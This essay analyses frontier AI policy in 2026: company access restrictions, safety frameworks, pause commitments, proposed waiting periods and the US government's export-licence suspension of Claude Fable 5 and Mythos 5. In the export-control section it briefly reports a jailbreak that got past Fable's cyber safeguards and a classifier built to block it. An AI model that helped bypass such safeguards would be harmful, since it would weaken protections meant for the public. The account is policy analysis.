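In the system card, Anthropic admitted that a sophisticated, well-funded state would have a "significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological capabilities without safeguards if it made a determined attempt, for example by stealing the weights. Anthropic did not think such states were prioritising this. Insiders are another danger. In 2024 the Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer on charges of stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies (Axios, *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets*, 2026).

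Security protects both the public and a developer's lead, so the developer has a commercial reason to pay for it. But if a stolen model helped someone make a weapon, the company would bear only part of the damage, and its own losses may not justify enough spending to protect everyone else. Anthropic's choices in February 2026 fit this concern. It kept its existing security and its ban on building competing models, but stopped promising to protect future models against theft by state-level attackers.

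### A test for safety rules

Three questions help separate restrictions that reduce danger from those that mainly protect a developer's lead. Does the developer name a harm the restriction prevents? Would it still make sense if the developer had no rivals? Do the developer's own teams have to follow it?

| Restriction | Names a harm | Makes sense without rivals | Binds the developer's own teams |
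|---|---|---|---|
| Terms against competing models | No | No | No |
| Fable 5's limits on AI development | Yes in the system card, no in the programmers' guide | Only if it also slows dangerous research in general | No |
| Ban on Chinese-controlled companies | Yes, use by a hostile state | Yes, though it covers many harmless customers | Not applicable |
| Measures against distillation | Yes, copies without safeguards | Only against copyists who would misuse or publish the model | No, developers distil their own models |
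| Protection of weights | Yes, use without any safeguards | Yes, since criminals and states could steal them | Yes, because employees can steal too |

A rule that fails the test may still prevent harm, and a company may have a fair reason to protect its products. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* argues that Anthropic could legitimately refuse to help rivals build frontier models even if its motive were partly competitive. But if a rule fails the test, the developer should defend it as a business decision or produce better evidence that it reduces danger.

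The question about rivals is hardest to apply when the feared harm is a race between developers, because a company without rivals would have no race to slow. A more useful check is whether a competitor with equally strong safeguards could get an exemption. Anthropic already verifies security workers and biologists, and it could examine other developers' safeguards similarly. If it blocked only careless rivals from using Fable for AI development, the rule would match the concern in its system card much more closely.

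The clearest problem with the Fable limit is that Anthropic's own teams used Mythos 5 extensively before its release, while Anthropic restricted outsiders partly because it feared faster AI development. The 14-day wait Anthropic announced in November applies a little of the same caution to its own researchers.

Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group Fast.ai, proposed reversing the restriction. The laboratory with the top-ranked model would agree not to use it for frontier AI research, while everyone else could. He argued that, "by definition", the frontier then could not advance. But the second-placed laboratory could use the leader's model to build a better one, which would advance the frontier before the rule applied to that laboratory. The proposal would stop the leader from using its best model to pull further ahead, but it could speed up AI development overall by giving every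 rival a stronger research tool.

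## Whether acting first shapes the industry

A leading developer can also influence its competitors by setting rules for itself. A pre-emptive framework is a set of rules on access or safety that a developer adopts before the law requires them or before rivals have comparable models. Supporters argue that a company in the lead can be somewhat cautious without losing customers, because they have no better alternative. They expect rivals to copy its rules and legislators to then write them into law, since it is easier to require something that companies already do. In their view, this makes the public safer than if everyone had waited for legislators to begin.

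Amodei says a theory of this kind, which he calls the "Race to the Top", led to the founding of Anthropic. His main example is recruitment. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always take more interest in the practice after a few such conversations, but he names no company and gives no figures. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes the idea but says that candidates who want to fit in at Anthropic may praise a practice they care little about, which would lead the other company to overestimate its importance to recruits.

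### How much caution a lead can pay for

Frontier AI developers hold only short leads over their rivals. Amodei estimates that the top US companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead China by more than 6 to 12 months (Parekh, 2026, in *AI*). With Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic was at most 65 days ahead of OpenAI in hacking ability, which is consistent with that estimate.

Developers can complete many useful measures within a few months. Classifiers, risk reports and outside testing require money and staff time but need not delay a launch for long. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and still had the top-ranked public model in November.

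Other protections take longer than any lead is likely to last. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy, saw no plausible way to protect model weights from state-backed thieves within about two years without pausing development, perhaps for years, or prioritizing security so heavily that the effect would be similar. A three-month lead is too short for that, so a leader's example is unlikely to spread the most demanding protections.

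### How closely rivals copied

Eleven companies published frontier safety frameworks after Anthropic released its first policy in September 2023. Anthropic's example mattered, but it doesn't account for all eleven. Williams and Freund say that many of the companies used Anthropic's policy as their model. OpenAI followed within three months and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Most of the others published theirs after a summit in Seoul that month, where 16 companies promised governments that they would write such documents. The idea also came partly from outside the industry, because Karnofsky had developed it with METR before he worked for Anthropic.

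The followers copied the structure more closely than the substance. OpenAI's framework ties safeguards to capability thresholds, as Anthropic's does, but the two companies disagree about whether cyberattacks need a threshold. Stelling and colleagues gave most of the frameworks low scores, which shows that a company could join the trend by publishing a document that committed it to very little.

Weaker terms may spread in the same way. In October 2024, Anthropic widened the exception it can use when rivals are less careful, and OpenAI adopted a comparable clause six months later. OpenAI may not have copied Anthropic, since any company in a race has reason to want such a clause. Williams and Freund feared that Anthropic's 2026 rewrite would encourage other companies to drop their own promises without adding anything like Anthropic's new Risk Reports.

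The quickest case of copying came in September 2026. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) promised on September 12 to give outside evaluators ongoing access to Anthropic similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive made the same promise that day. Parekh (2026) recounts in *‘All Together Now’ in AI. Anthropic, OpenAI & Elon’s ‘Blip 3.0’* that by the evening, the heads of xAI and Google DeepMind had also publicly backed Amodei's call to slow down. Later that month, the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement, recommended similar evaluators across the industry. But carrying out such a promise takes more work than announcing it, and the access OpenAI granted its first assessors in November fell short of what it had promised.

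The company with the strongest model does not always set the example. OpenAI began verifying security workers in February 2026, two months before Anthropic opened its own programme.

### What three laws took over

Williams and Freund describe the company frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. All three adopted the basic requirement that a developer write down how it will detect and control catastrophic risks.

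California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, which safeguards it applies, how it protects its weights and how it handles risks from internal use. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty. The version the legislature first passed would also have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but lawmakers removed the ban when they aligned the act with California's law.

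The EU's AI Act places binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a Code of Practice sets out one way to meet them. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter promise to write a framework, to report on each model before it goes on the market, and to go ahead only if they judge the remaining risk acceptable by criteria they choose themselves.

| | Company practice made into a duty | What the government added | What the company still decides |
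|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Publish a framework and follow it | Fines, incident reports within 15 days, legal protection for whistleblowers | Where thresholds lie, and when to stop |
| RAISE Act | Publish a framework and follow it | Fines, incident reports within 72 hours | Where thresholds lie, and when to stop |
| EU Code of Practice | Write a framework and report on each model | Oversight by the European Commission | How much risk is acceptable |

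This is good evidence that company practices can become law, but it also shows the limits of that process. Karnofsky thinks a requirement to have a policy like Anthropic's makes up much of the most promising legislation, but he knows of no law that comes close to requiring particular ambitious safeguards or a pause under stated conditions. In his experience, policymakers care a great deal about whether a measure is feasible without slowing the industry, and they can see that it is when companies have already adopted it.

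A leading developer's conduct can therefore help or hinder regulation. If Anthropic runs strong classifiers, a legislator who wants to require them can cite its example to answer the complaint that they are impractical. But if Anthropic says that pausing alone would be too damaging for any company, a legislator who proposes compulsory pauses can't cite it as a precedent.

### Karnofsky's defence of dropping the pause

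A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a less careful rival. This is a collective-action problem: each company might prefer that all slow down, but none wants to be the only one. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" the automation of AI research. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a coordinated slowdown.

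Anthropic gave the same problem as its main reason for dropping the implied promise to pause if its safeguards were not ready. In defending the change, Karnofsky goes further and says a voluntary pause was never a central aim of these policies. He says they were meant to push companies to build safeguards sooner, try out practices that laws could later adopt, and build agreement about the risks. In his view, a policy can do all of this without a promise to stop.

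Much of Karnofsky's argument concerns what he calls the "grey zone", a possibly long period when a company cannot show that a model is safe but cannot yet convince others that it is dangerous. Anthropic turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk of a model helping with weapons was low. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still lacked compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that a company that paused in this zone would look alarmist, while its rivals would find it easier to raise money and hire staff.

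Karnofsky also thinks impossible targets do harm inside a company. Besides discouraging Anthropic from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, the targets gave staff little to aim for. Staff had worked hard on resisting jailbreaks because the goal was hard but achievable. The next level of security was so far out of reach that they either tried long shots or made routine improvements. He compares this to a runner, who goes faster when trying for a personal best than for a world record.

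Williams and Freund accept that the collective-action problem is real, but argue that if only regulation can solve it, Anthropic should press for strong regulation. In their view, Anthropic did less of this than its own reasoning required. Karnofsky's defence does not fully answer this argument. They also list promises Anthropic could have made with little sacrifice, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or a board vote before it releases a model above a certain capability. None of these would have required it to stop while others continued.

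A company's example also persuades others only if they expect it to last. Karnofsky takes significant responsibility for the change and says Anthropic was at fault for letting people believe its commitment was binding. Others dispute his account and think the original commitment was stronger than he now suggests. Either way, rivals and legislators have learned that Anthropic may withdraw a promise before it has to act on it.

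### Promises that depend on competitors

Some of the commitments that replaced Anthropic's implied promise to pause depend on what its competitors do. If Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor's protections work better than its own, it will make a significant effort to match them, provided the cost is similar. Williams and Freund think other companies should adopt the same rule. If they all did, an improvement at one company would oblige the others to try to match it, and good practices would depend less on publicity or goodwill to spread.

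The rule requires knowledge that companies rarely have. Karnofsky says it is very hard to find out how well rivals protect their models, or even what those models can do while still in training or internal use. When a rival publishes little, Anthropic therefore has limited information about what to match.

Anthropic also promises to delay developing and releasing a highly capable model, as needed, if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong argument that catastrophic risk from the model will stay low. The commitment applies only while Anthropic believes it still has that lead. This avoids the main objection to pausing alone, which is that a competitor could overtake the company.

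Under the promise, Anthropic would have to delay only until its rivals had nearly caught up. Suppose it is three months ahead and considers any lead under one month too small to count. After a two-month delay, its lead would have shrunk to one month and the promise would lapse. If the safety problem took six months to solve, Anthropic would be free to resume four months before the solution was ready.

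Anthropic decides for itself whether it leads, and Amodei's description of the race suggests it will usually conclude that it does not. Karnofsky describes these clauses as signals of intention and thinks both their benefits and their drawbacks are fairly small.

### When an example changes a rival's choice

Whether one company's restraint spreads depends on what its rivals want. Suppose two labs each have a powerful new model and must choose whether to hold it back until the safeguards are ready or release it now. In the invented scores below, higher is better, and lab A's score comes first in each pair.

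In an assurance game, each lab prefers to hold back if the other does the same, perhaps because both fear an accident that would discredit the whole industry.

| Assurance game | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If A moves first and visibly holds back, B scores 4 by doing the same and only 3 by releasing. A can therefore expect B to follow, so it can safely go first. Without a visible example, each lab has to guess what the other will do. If A thinks B will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* to A on average, and releasing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = *p* + 2. Holding back is better only if *p* is above two thirds. Both labs may therefore release their models, although each would prefer that neither did.

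In a prisoner's dilemma, releasing pays more whatever the other lab does.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A releases | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Here, if A holds back, B releases, because it then scores 4 instead of 3. A scores 0, but would have scored 1 if it had also released. Setting an example fails, even though both labs would score 3 instead of 1 if they could make each other hold back.

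An outside penalty or reward can change the result. If a government fined labs 2 points for releasing early, releasing would score 2 or −1 while holding back would still score 3 or 0, so both labs would hold back. A 2-point reward for holding back would have the same effect. Amodei's claim about recruits implies that such a reward exists, in the form of better staff, loyal customers and favourable coverage. It would change a lab's choice only if it outweighed the profit from an early release.

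Public statements in 2026 make the industry sound like an assurance game. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote in early September that he expected AI labs to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons. The employees' statement and the quick support for Amodei's essay give the same impression. But each lab would also have reason to praise restraint in a prisoner's dilemma, since it gains when the others practise it. Actions that cost the labs money are better evidence, but there have been few.

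The industry also has more than two companies. Karnofsky rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma because he thinks some companies not far behind the leaders would see a pause purely as an opportunity. Such a company might refuse even an enforceable agreement. The leaders could then influence each other by example while the risk from everyone else continued to grow.

### The steps of November 2026

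The most direct test of the theory is the six-week training delay that Anthropic announced on 30 November. The company wanted the time mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in so close a race. Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities teams to safety and security work, and more than 100 others were following. Parekh notes that Amodei presents the voluntary steps as experiments, not permanent commitments.

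The delay supports part of Karnofsky's defence. Nine months after Anthropic withdrew its implied promise to pause, it slowed down though no rule required it to. But it chose a length it could manage, and nothing stops it from choosing differently next time.

Amodei also proposed a waiting period, required by law, of perhaps 60 to 90 days during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of later ones. A qualified agency could extend the period substantially. This is meant to prevent a runaway cycle in which each model builds its successor without human understanding. Anthropic's own 14-day wait is a short trial of the same idea.

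Two groups have estimated how much time these measures would gain. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) gives forecasts from the AI Futures Project, which models the speed of AI development. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same organisation's model to estimate the effect on when superintelligence arrives.

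| Measure | Source | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Lifland | 2 to 3 days until dangerous capabilities |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Lifland | About 2 weeks until AI can do all AI research, 4 weeks until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 14-day wait for every new frontier model | Gould and Bostock | 37 days until superintelligence |
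| 60-to-90-day wait for every improved model | Lifland | About 2 months until AI can do all AI research, 3.5 to 5 months until it can do nearly all white-collar work |
| 60-day wait for every new frontier model | Gould and Bostock | 126 days until superintelligence |

The training delay gains so little because staff keep improving their methods and running experiments during the six weeks. The company loses only what one large training run would have contributed in that time. A waiting period has more effect because it applies to each new generation of models, but researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

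The estimates are uncertain, and they do not confirm each other because they come from the same model. Lifland thinks the figure of 2 to 3 days is slightly too low, but he also generously assumes that the legal wait would start in January 2027 and cover every small improvement. Still, the estimates fall far short of Amodei's goal. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the danger, and 126 days is about a third of a year.

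Critics who want a halt were unimpressed. Häggström had compared Amodei's plan to slowing from 90 to 50 kilometres an hour while driving near a cliff in thick fog. After reading the details, he changed the 50 to 85 (*Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, 2026). Lifland calls the essay a step in the right direction but thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. The US lead over China is much shorter than that, so he wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible and governments to seek an international agreement.

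The forecast of 2 to 3 days covers only when dangerous abilities arrive, not how well Anthropic will have protected the model by then. Six weeks of security work could make theft harder even if those abilities arrive almost as soon. The delay's influence on other companies could also matter more than the time it adds. The clearest sign of that influence would be another leading company postponing a training run without first having an accident. OpenAI's pause in September does not qualify, because it followed an incident with one of its own models.

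### OpenAI's proposed limits

OpenAI published a different plan on the same day as Amodei's essay. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control, and they think every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

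Under the plan, the limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's abilities grew. A lab would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what models do. OpenAI suggests measuring capability by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reports that Pachocki had proposed this shared measure a week earlier and had published OpenAI's own scores.

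OpenAI cites the collective-action problem as its reason for wanting shared rules. It says that its September pause came at "a real competitive cost" and that labs should not fall behind for being careful. But OpenAI's plan does not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a lab that broke the rules. In terms of the two games, the plan could help labs that already want to hold back to coordinate, but it contains no penalty to restrain a lab that is always better off releasing.

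The choice of measure also matters because reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A lab close to a perplexity limit could focus on reinforcement learning, and its model could gain dangerous skills while its perplexity score stayed the same.

Anthropic and OpenAI were both asking for common rules by the end of November, which is some evidence that public restraint had become respectable among the leading developers. OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* had called in September for common measurements and incident reports, with the United States in the lead. But Anthropic wanted to control how soon a company may use a new model for research, while OpenAI wanted to control how capable a model may become. The argument for acting first depends on one leader setting one example for others to copy.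 When two companies of similar strength make different proposals, legislators have to choose between them or write something else.

### The leaked bill and the charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when rules serve the companies they govern instead of the public. A leading developer can adopt a practice that suits it, then persuade legislators to make the practice compulsory, leaving its competitors to bear the cost of catching up.

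Amodei acknowledges that people have accused Anthropic of this. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes him as again asking the government to impose his own proposed rules on every frontier company, and says the proposals have met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic. OpenAI attracted similar suspicion when it published a blueprint for federal law. Most commentators asked why it had written one, according to a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology (2026).

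One reply is that the proposed rules would cover only companies at or near the frontier. Lawfare notes that Amodei has repeatedly asked legislators to reduce the burden on smaller developers. This weakens the claim that Anthropic wants to crush start-ups. The concern remains for companies just below the frontier that hope to reach it, since they would bear the full burden of the rules as soon as they became serious competitors.

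Better evidence came on 16 October 2026, when Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web reported that safety advocates attacked it for being weaker than the main bill under discussion. Evaluators would not have needed a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

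The criticism fits poorly with the usual charge of regulatory capture. A company that wanted to shut out competitors would ask for expensive licences and strict tests, but Anthropic's bill required less than its critics wanted. Capture can also take the form of a weak national law that replaces stronger state laws. Such a law would let a company say it had accepted regulation while sparing it from stricter rules in California or New York. The leaked bill fits this pattern better.

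It also differed from what Amodei said in public. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that he had called for mandatory testing in June. His November essay was stricter than the bill on each disputed point.

| Question | Leaked bill, October | Amodei's essay, November |
|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models? | Evaluators without a licence | Government agencies or outside organisations that they license |
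| When can the government block a model? | After it shows a court an imminent catastrophic risk | When it finds an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process |
| What happens to state laws? | The bill overrides some of them | States may go further in most areas |

Amodei also writes in the essay that complying with a new law should not protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes through carelessness, a position a company would not volunteer if it mainly wanted to protect itself.

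One innocent explanation for the gap between the documents is that a draft for Congress has to attract votes. Other federal proposals make similar concessions. A bipartisan draft in June would have overridden state AI laws for three years, and a safety group said it did too little about the dangers, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Anthropic may have offered what it thought could pass, then asked for more after the backlash. Legislators still have good reason to judge the company by the bills it circulates as well as by its essays. Outsiders could object to the weak provisions only after the bill leaked, so making it public did some good.

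### Early rules compared with waiting

Political institutions are slow to legislate, as Amodei argues in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. California's law came two years after Anthropic's first policy, and until then a company's own rules were often the only ones that applied to catastrophic risks.

Anthropic's rules had some effect inside the company. Karnofsky believes that without something like its policy, Anthropic would not have made its models so resistant to jailbreaks that seek help with weapons. The work required many departments to cooperate, including teams that had other priorities and disagreed about the danger. A public goal gave them a common reason to do it, and one executive was responsible for following it up. Karnofsky is defending a programme he worked on, but he is candid about its failures. He is unsure whether the jailbreak work deserved so much effort, and he worries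 that the focus on guarding model weights drew attention away from more ordinary security.

Amodei admits to "a real tension" in staying ahead, because a leader has more power to pull others towards good practice but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz is harsher, arguing that Anthropic is racing to build superintelligence so that it can also race to the top on safety, and that it draws its rivals into both races. If he is right that even the best safety practices are still inadequate, improving them this way does not justify speeding up the race to superintelligence.

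Nobody can observe how the industry would have developed without Anthropic, so neither side can use the record to settle whether acting first shaped it. But Amodei concedes in a footnote that the Race to the Top still works, though less powerfully, for a company that is not in the lead. A developer in second or third place can still publish a framework, give outside evaluators access to its models and support a strict law. The case for adopting rules early is therefore stronger than the case for building the most powerful model first in order to adopt them.

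## When a government takes over access decisions

Supporters of early company rules expect legislators to copy those rules eventually. In June 2026, about two months after Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview, the US government began deciding who could use particular models. It used an executive order, an export licence requirement and a request to OpenAI rather than waiting for a new law.

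### The June order

On 2 June President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave federal agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework for the most capable models. A developer can ask whether its model counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days and work with officials to choose the "trusted partners" who get access next.

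In the order, the 30 days come before the developer gives the model to other trusted partners, though news reports often described them as a review before public release. The public could therefore wait longer. If the government took 30 days and the partners then had exclusive access for another 30, ordinary customers would wait 60.

Trump had planned to sign a broader version of the order on 21 May but postponed it because he disliked "certain aspects". Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*, writes that Trump reportedly changed his mind after calls from David Sacks, his former AI adviser, and other technology leaders. According to the lobbying firm BGR Group (2026), the May draft allowed the government up to 90 days, while some industry officials had wanted 14.

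The signed order does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models, and it gives companies no rights they could enforce in court. It also leaves the agencies' existing legal powers intact. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used one of those powers to demand a licence.

### The licence requirement for Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to selected partners on 9 June. On 12 June, it received a letter from the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick. Lutnick wrote that, "until further notice", Anthropic needed a licence to export either model anywhere in the world or release it to any foreign person (News Times' *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026)). The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality,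 so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that one company needs a licence for a particular export. These letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had previously used them to block sales of advanced chips to China. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told a House committee in July that other departments had not reviewed the Anthropic letter and that the law did not require them to, as S&P Global (2026) reported.

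The government did not publish the letter or its reasons. Bloomberg obtained the letter and published it on 16 June, but the letter did not explain which military or intelligence uses of the models worried the department. People had to piece the reasons together from the two sides' accounts.

They agree that researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies much of its computing, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. According to Sacks, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, Anthropic refused, and the government imposed the control as a last resort (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Sacks said that the bypass made a "cyber weapon" usable.

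In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic replied that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak. It said the method amounted to asking Fable to read a particular program and fix its flaws, which had turned up a few minor, already known flaws. Anthropic later reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that Fable had also written code showing how to exploit one of the flaws. It found that all eight other models it tested could write the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

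Anthropic was testing its own defence, but Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reached a similar view after reviewing an analysis of Amazon's research. He found no risk that other public models did not already present. On this evidence, the reported bypass added almost no risk. The government had a better argument available, because officials could reasonably fear that someone would find a wider gap in Fable's safeguards. Fable and Mythos share the same weights, so only those safeguards kept the public from using Mythos-level hacking abilities, and someone had found a gap in them within three days. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a jailbreak that unlocked a broad range of abilities.

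### Whether answering a prompt is an export

The Commerce Department relied on two legal provisions. One lets it place interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) finds no precedent for using the second provision against every foreign person.

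It is also doubtful that a customer who sends a prompt and reads the answer has received an export. Under US rules, releasing technology to a foreign national counts as a "deemed export" even if the technology never leaves the country. This plausibly covers an employee who handles the model's weights, but a customer never sees them. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS treated remote use of cloud software as outside its control unless technology or source code changed hands. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if BIS already had that power.

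Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that access to a model does not amount to release just because customers can extract its abilities through distillation. The essay compares this to ordinary software, where engineers can laboriously reconstruct source code from a finished program, but the rules do not treat giving a foreign national the program as a deemed export.

Rozenshtein thinks the government's position is at least plausible, because some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. But this would support a ban on all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters could not stop those answers, which was the point in dispute. He also notes that restricting foreign staff could exclude some of the researchers needed to repair the safeguards.

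### How access came back

On 26 June Lutnick let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organisations on an attached list, and to foreign employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. He warned that he could change the list "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). Fable 5 remained unavailable, so the model with fewer safeguards returned before the one built for the public. That order makes sense if officials trusted a short list of known defenders more than they trusted a filter.

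Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable the next day. By then it had trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged harmless programming requests more often. Anthropic also promised to give government testers earlier access to new models and their safeguards, to report serious jailbreaks quickly, and to supply staff and computing power for joint research. DW reports that Lutnick linked lifting the controls to Anthropic's agreement to address security risks and cooperate with the government.

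The June order had made such cooperation voluntary. Anthropic made these promises while it needed the same government's permission to sell its best product, although it had already worked with federal testers for nearly two years. The government's influence also continued after the licence requirement ended. On 30 June Anthropic was still coordinating with it on when the other members of Project Glasswing, American and foreign, could use Mythos 5.

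Lutnick had no published standard for how serious a jailbreak must be before the government withdraws a model. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting one after the dispute. Their standard would score a jailbreak on how much ability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it unlocks, how easily someone can turn it into an attack, and how easily others can find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score very low on the first measure.

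### Approved customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

While Fable was still unavailable, the US government asked OpenAI to restrict a model before its release, the first time it had asked this of an American AI company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff on 24 June that officials would be "approving access customer by customer". According to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026), the request came out of talks with two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology policy.

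OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 Sol to about 20 approved customers on 26 June. It said the model did not cross the company's own risk threshold, but acknowledged there could be unforeseen risks (O'Brien, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*). OpenAI publicly objected to this kind of process becoming the "long-term default". The Commerce Department approved a general release after its AI testing centre, CAISI, ran more tests (The Decoder, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday*). The model became available to the public on 9 July (Quartz, 2026).

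OpenAI could in principle have refused the request, but it had just seen the government take two of Anthropic's models off the market. In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model if they did not follow the order's procedure. That answer made it hard for developers to treat the 30-day review as optional.

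### Who could object

| Model | Instrument | Public explanation from the government | Who could contest it | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Licence requirement | No detailed findings | Anthropic, by applying to Commerce for a licence; customers, by suing | 18 days, with access restored a day later |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Licence requirement | No detailed findings | Anthropic, by applying to Commerce for a licence; customers, by suing | 14 days for listed US organisations, at least 18 for others |
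| GPT-5.6 Sol | Request to OpenAI | General concern about cybersecurity | OpenAI, by refusing | 13 days |

Anthropic could ask for a licence, but the department that had imposed the requirement would decide. Legion LegalTech, a customer that had used Fable and had employees in Canada, sued in Washington on 23 June and asked a judge to cancel the directive (The Next Web, 2026). Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access. The suit therefore did not settle whether model access counts as an export. A restriction this short can end before a judge rules on it, leaving the government free to try the same power again.

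Two Democrats and two Republicans in Congress wrote to Lutnick on 18 June, asking for the technical evidence, the conditions for lifting the control and the name of the official who would decide whether to restore the model (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026).

A customer whom the administration left off OpenAI's list was in an even weaker position, with no published criteria to explain why others were included and no formal order to challenge. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who co-wrote a bill to regulate AI, described the arrangement as "No law. No process. No oversight."

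### The September accord

The order's framework did not end the secrecy. In a letter that Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) published on 9 September, a coalition of advocates asked Trump to release the framework and warned that the government was getting priority access to frontier models through a confidential process. There may be good reason to classify tests that reveal how to attack a system, but that does not explain why the rules for choosing partners, or the time limits, should also be secret.

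The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which companies signed with Trump on 29 September, contains voluntary commitments on developers' internal controls. ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for all AI.) Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they know what to check the companies against.

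The companies now make the access decision again for most customers. By November, Anthropic was vetting applicants for its Mythos models itself, and the government helped only with the highest cyber tier.

### The cryptography findings of December

In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that, while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government first. They did not name the algorithms and are withholding their methods.

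The companies see no immediate threat to the public. They say the weaknesses do not affect the newer US encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers. Both companies now plan to switch to those standards in the first half of 2027, sooner than they had intended. The Record reported that Britain's cybersecurity agency, which the US government had briefed, confirmed that the discovery was new and valid. The Financial Times reported that the discovery does not break RSA-2048, a standard that banks and shops use online.

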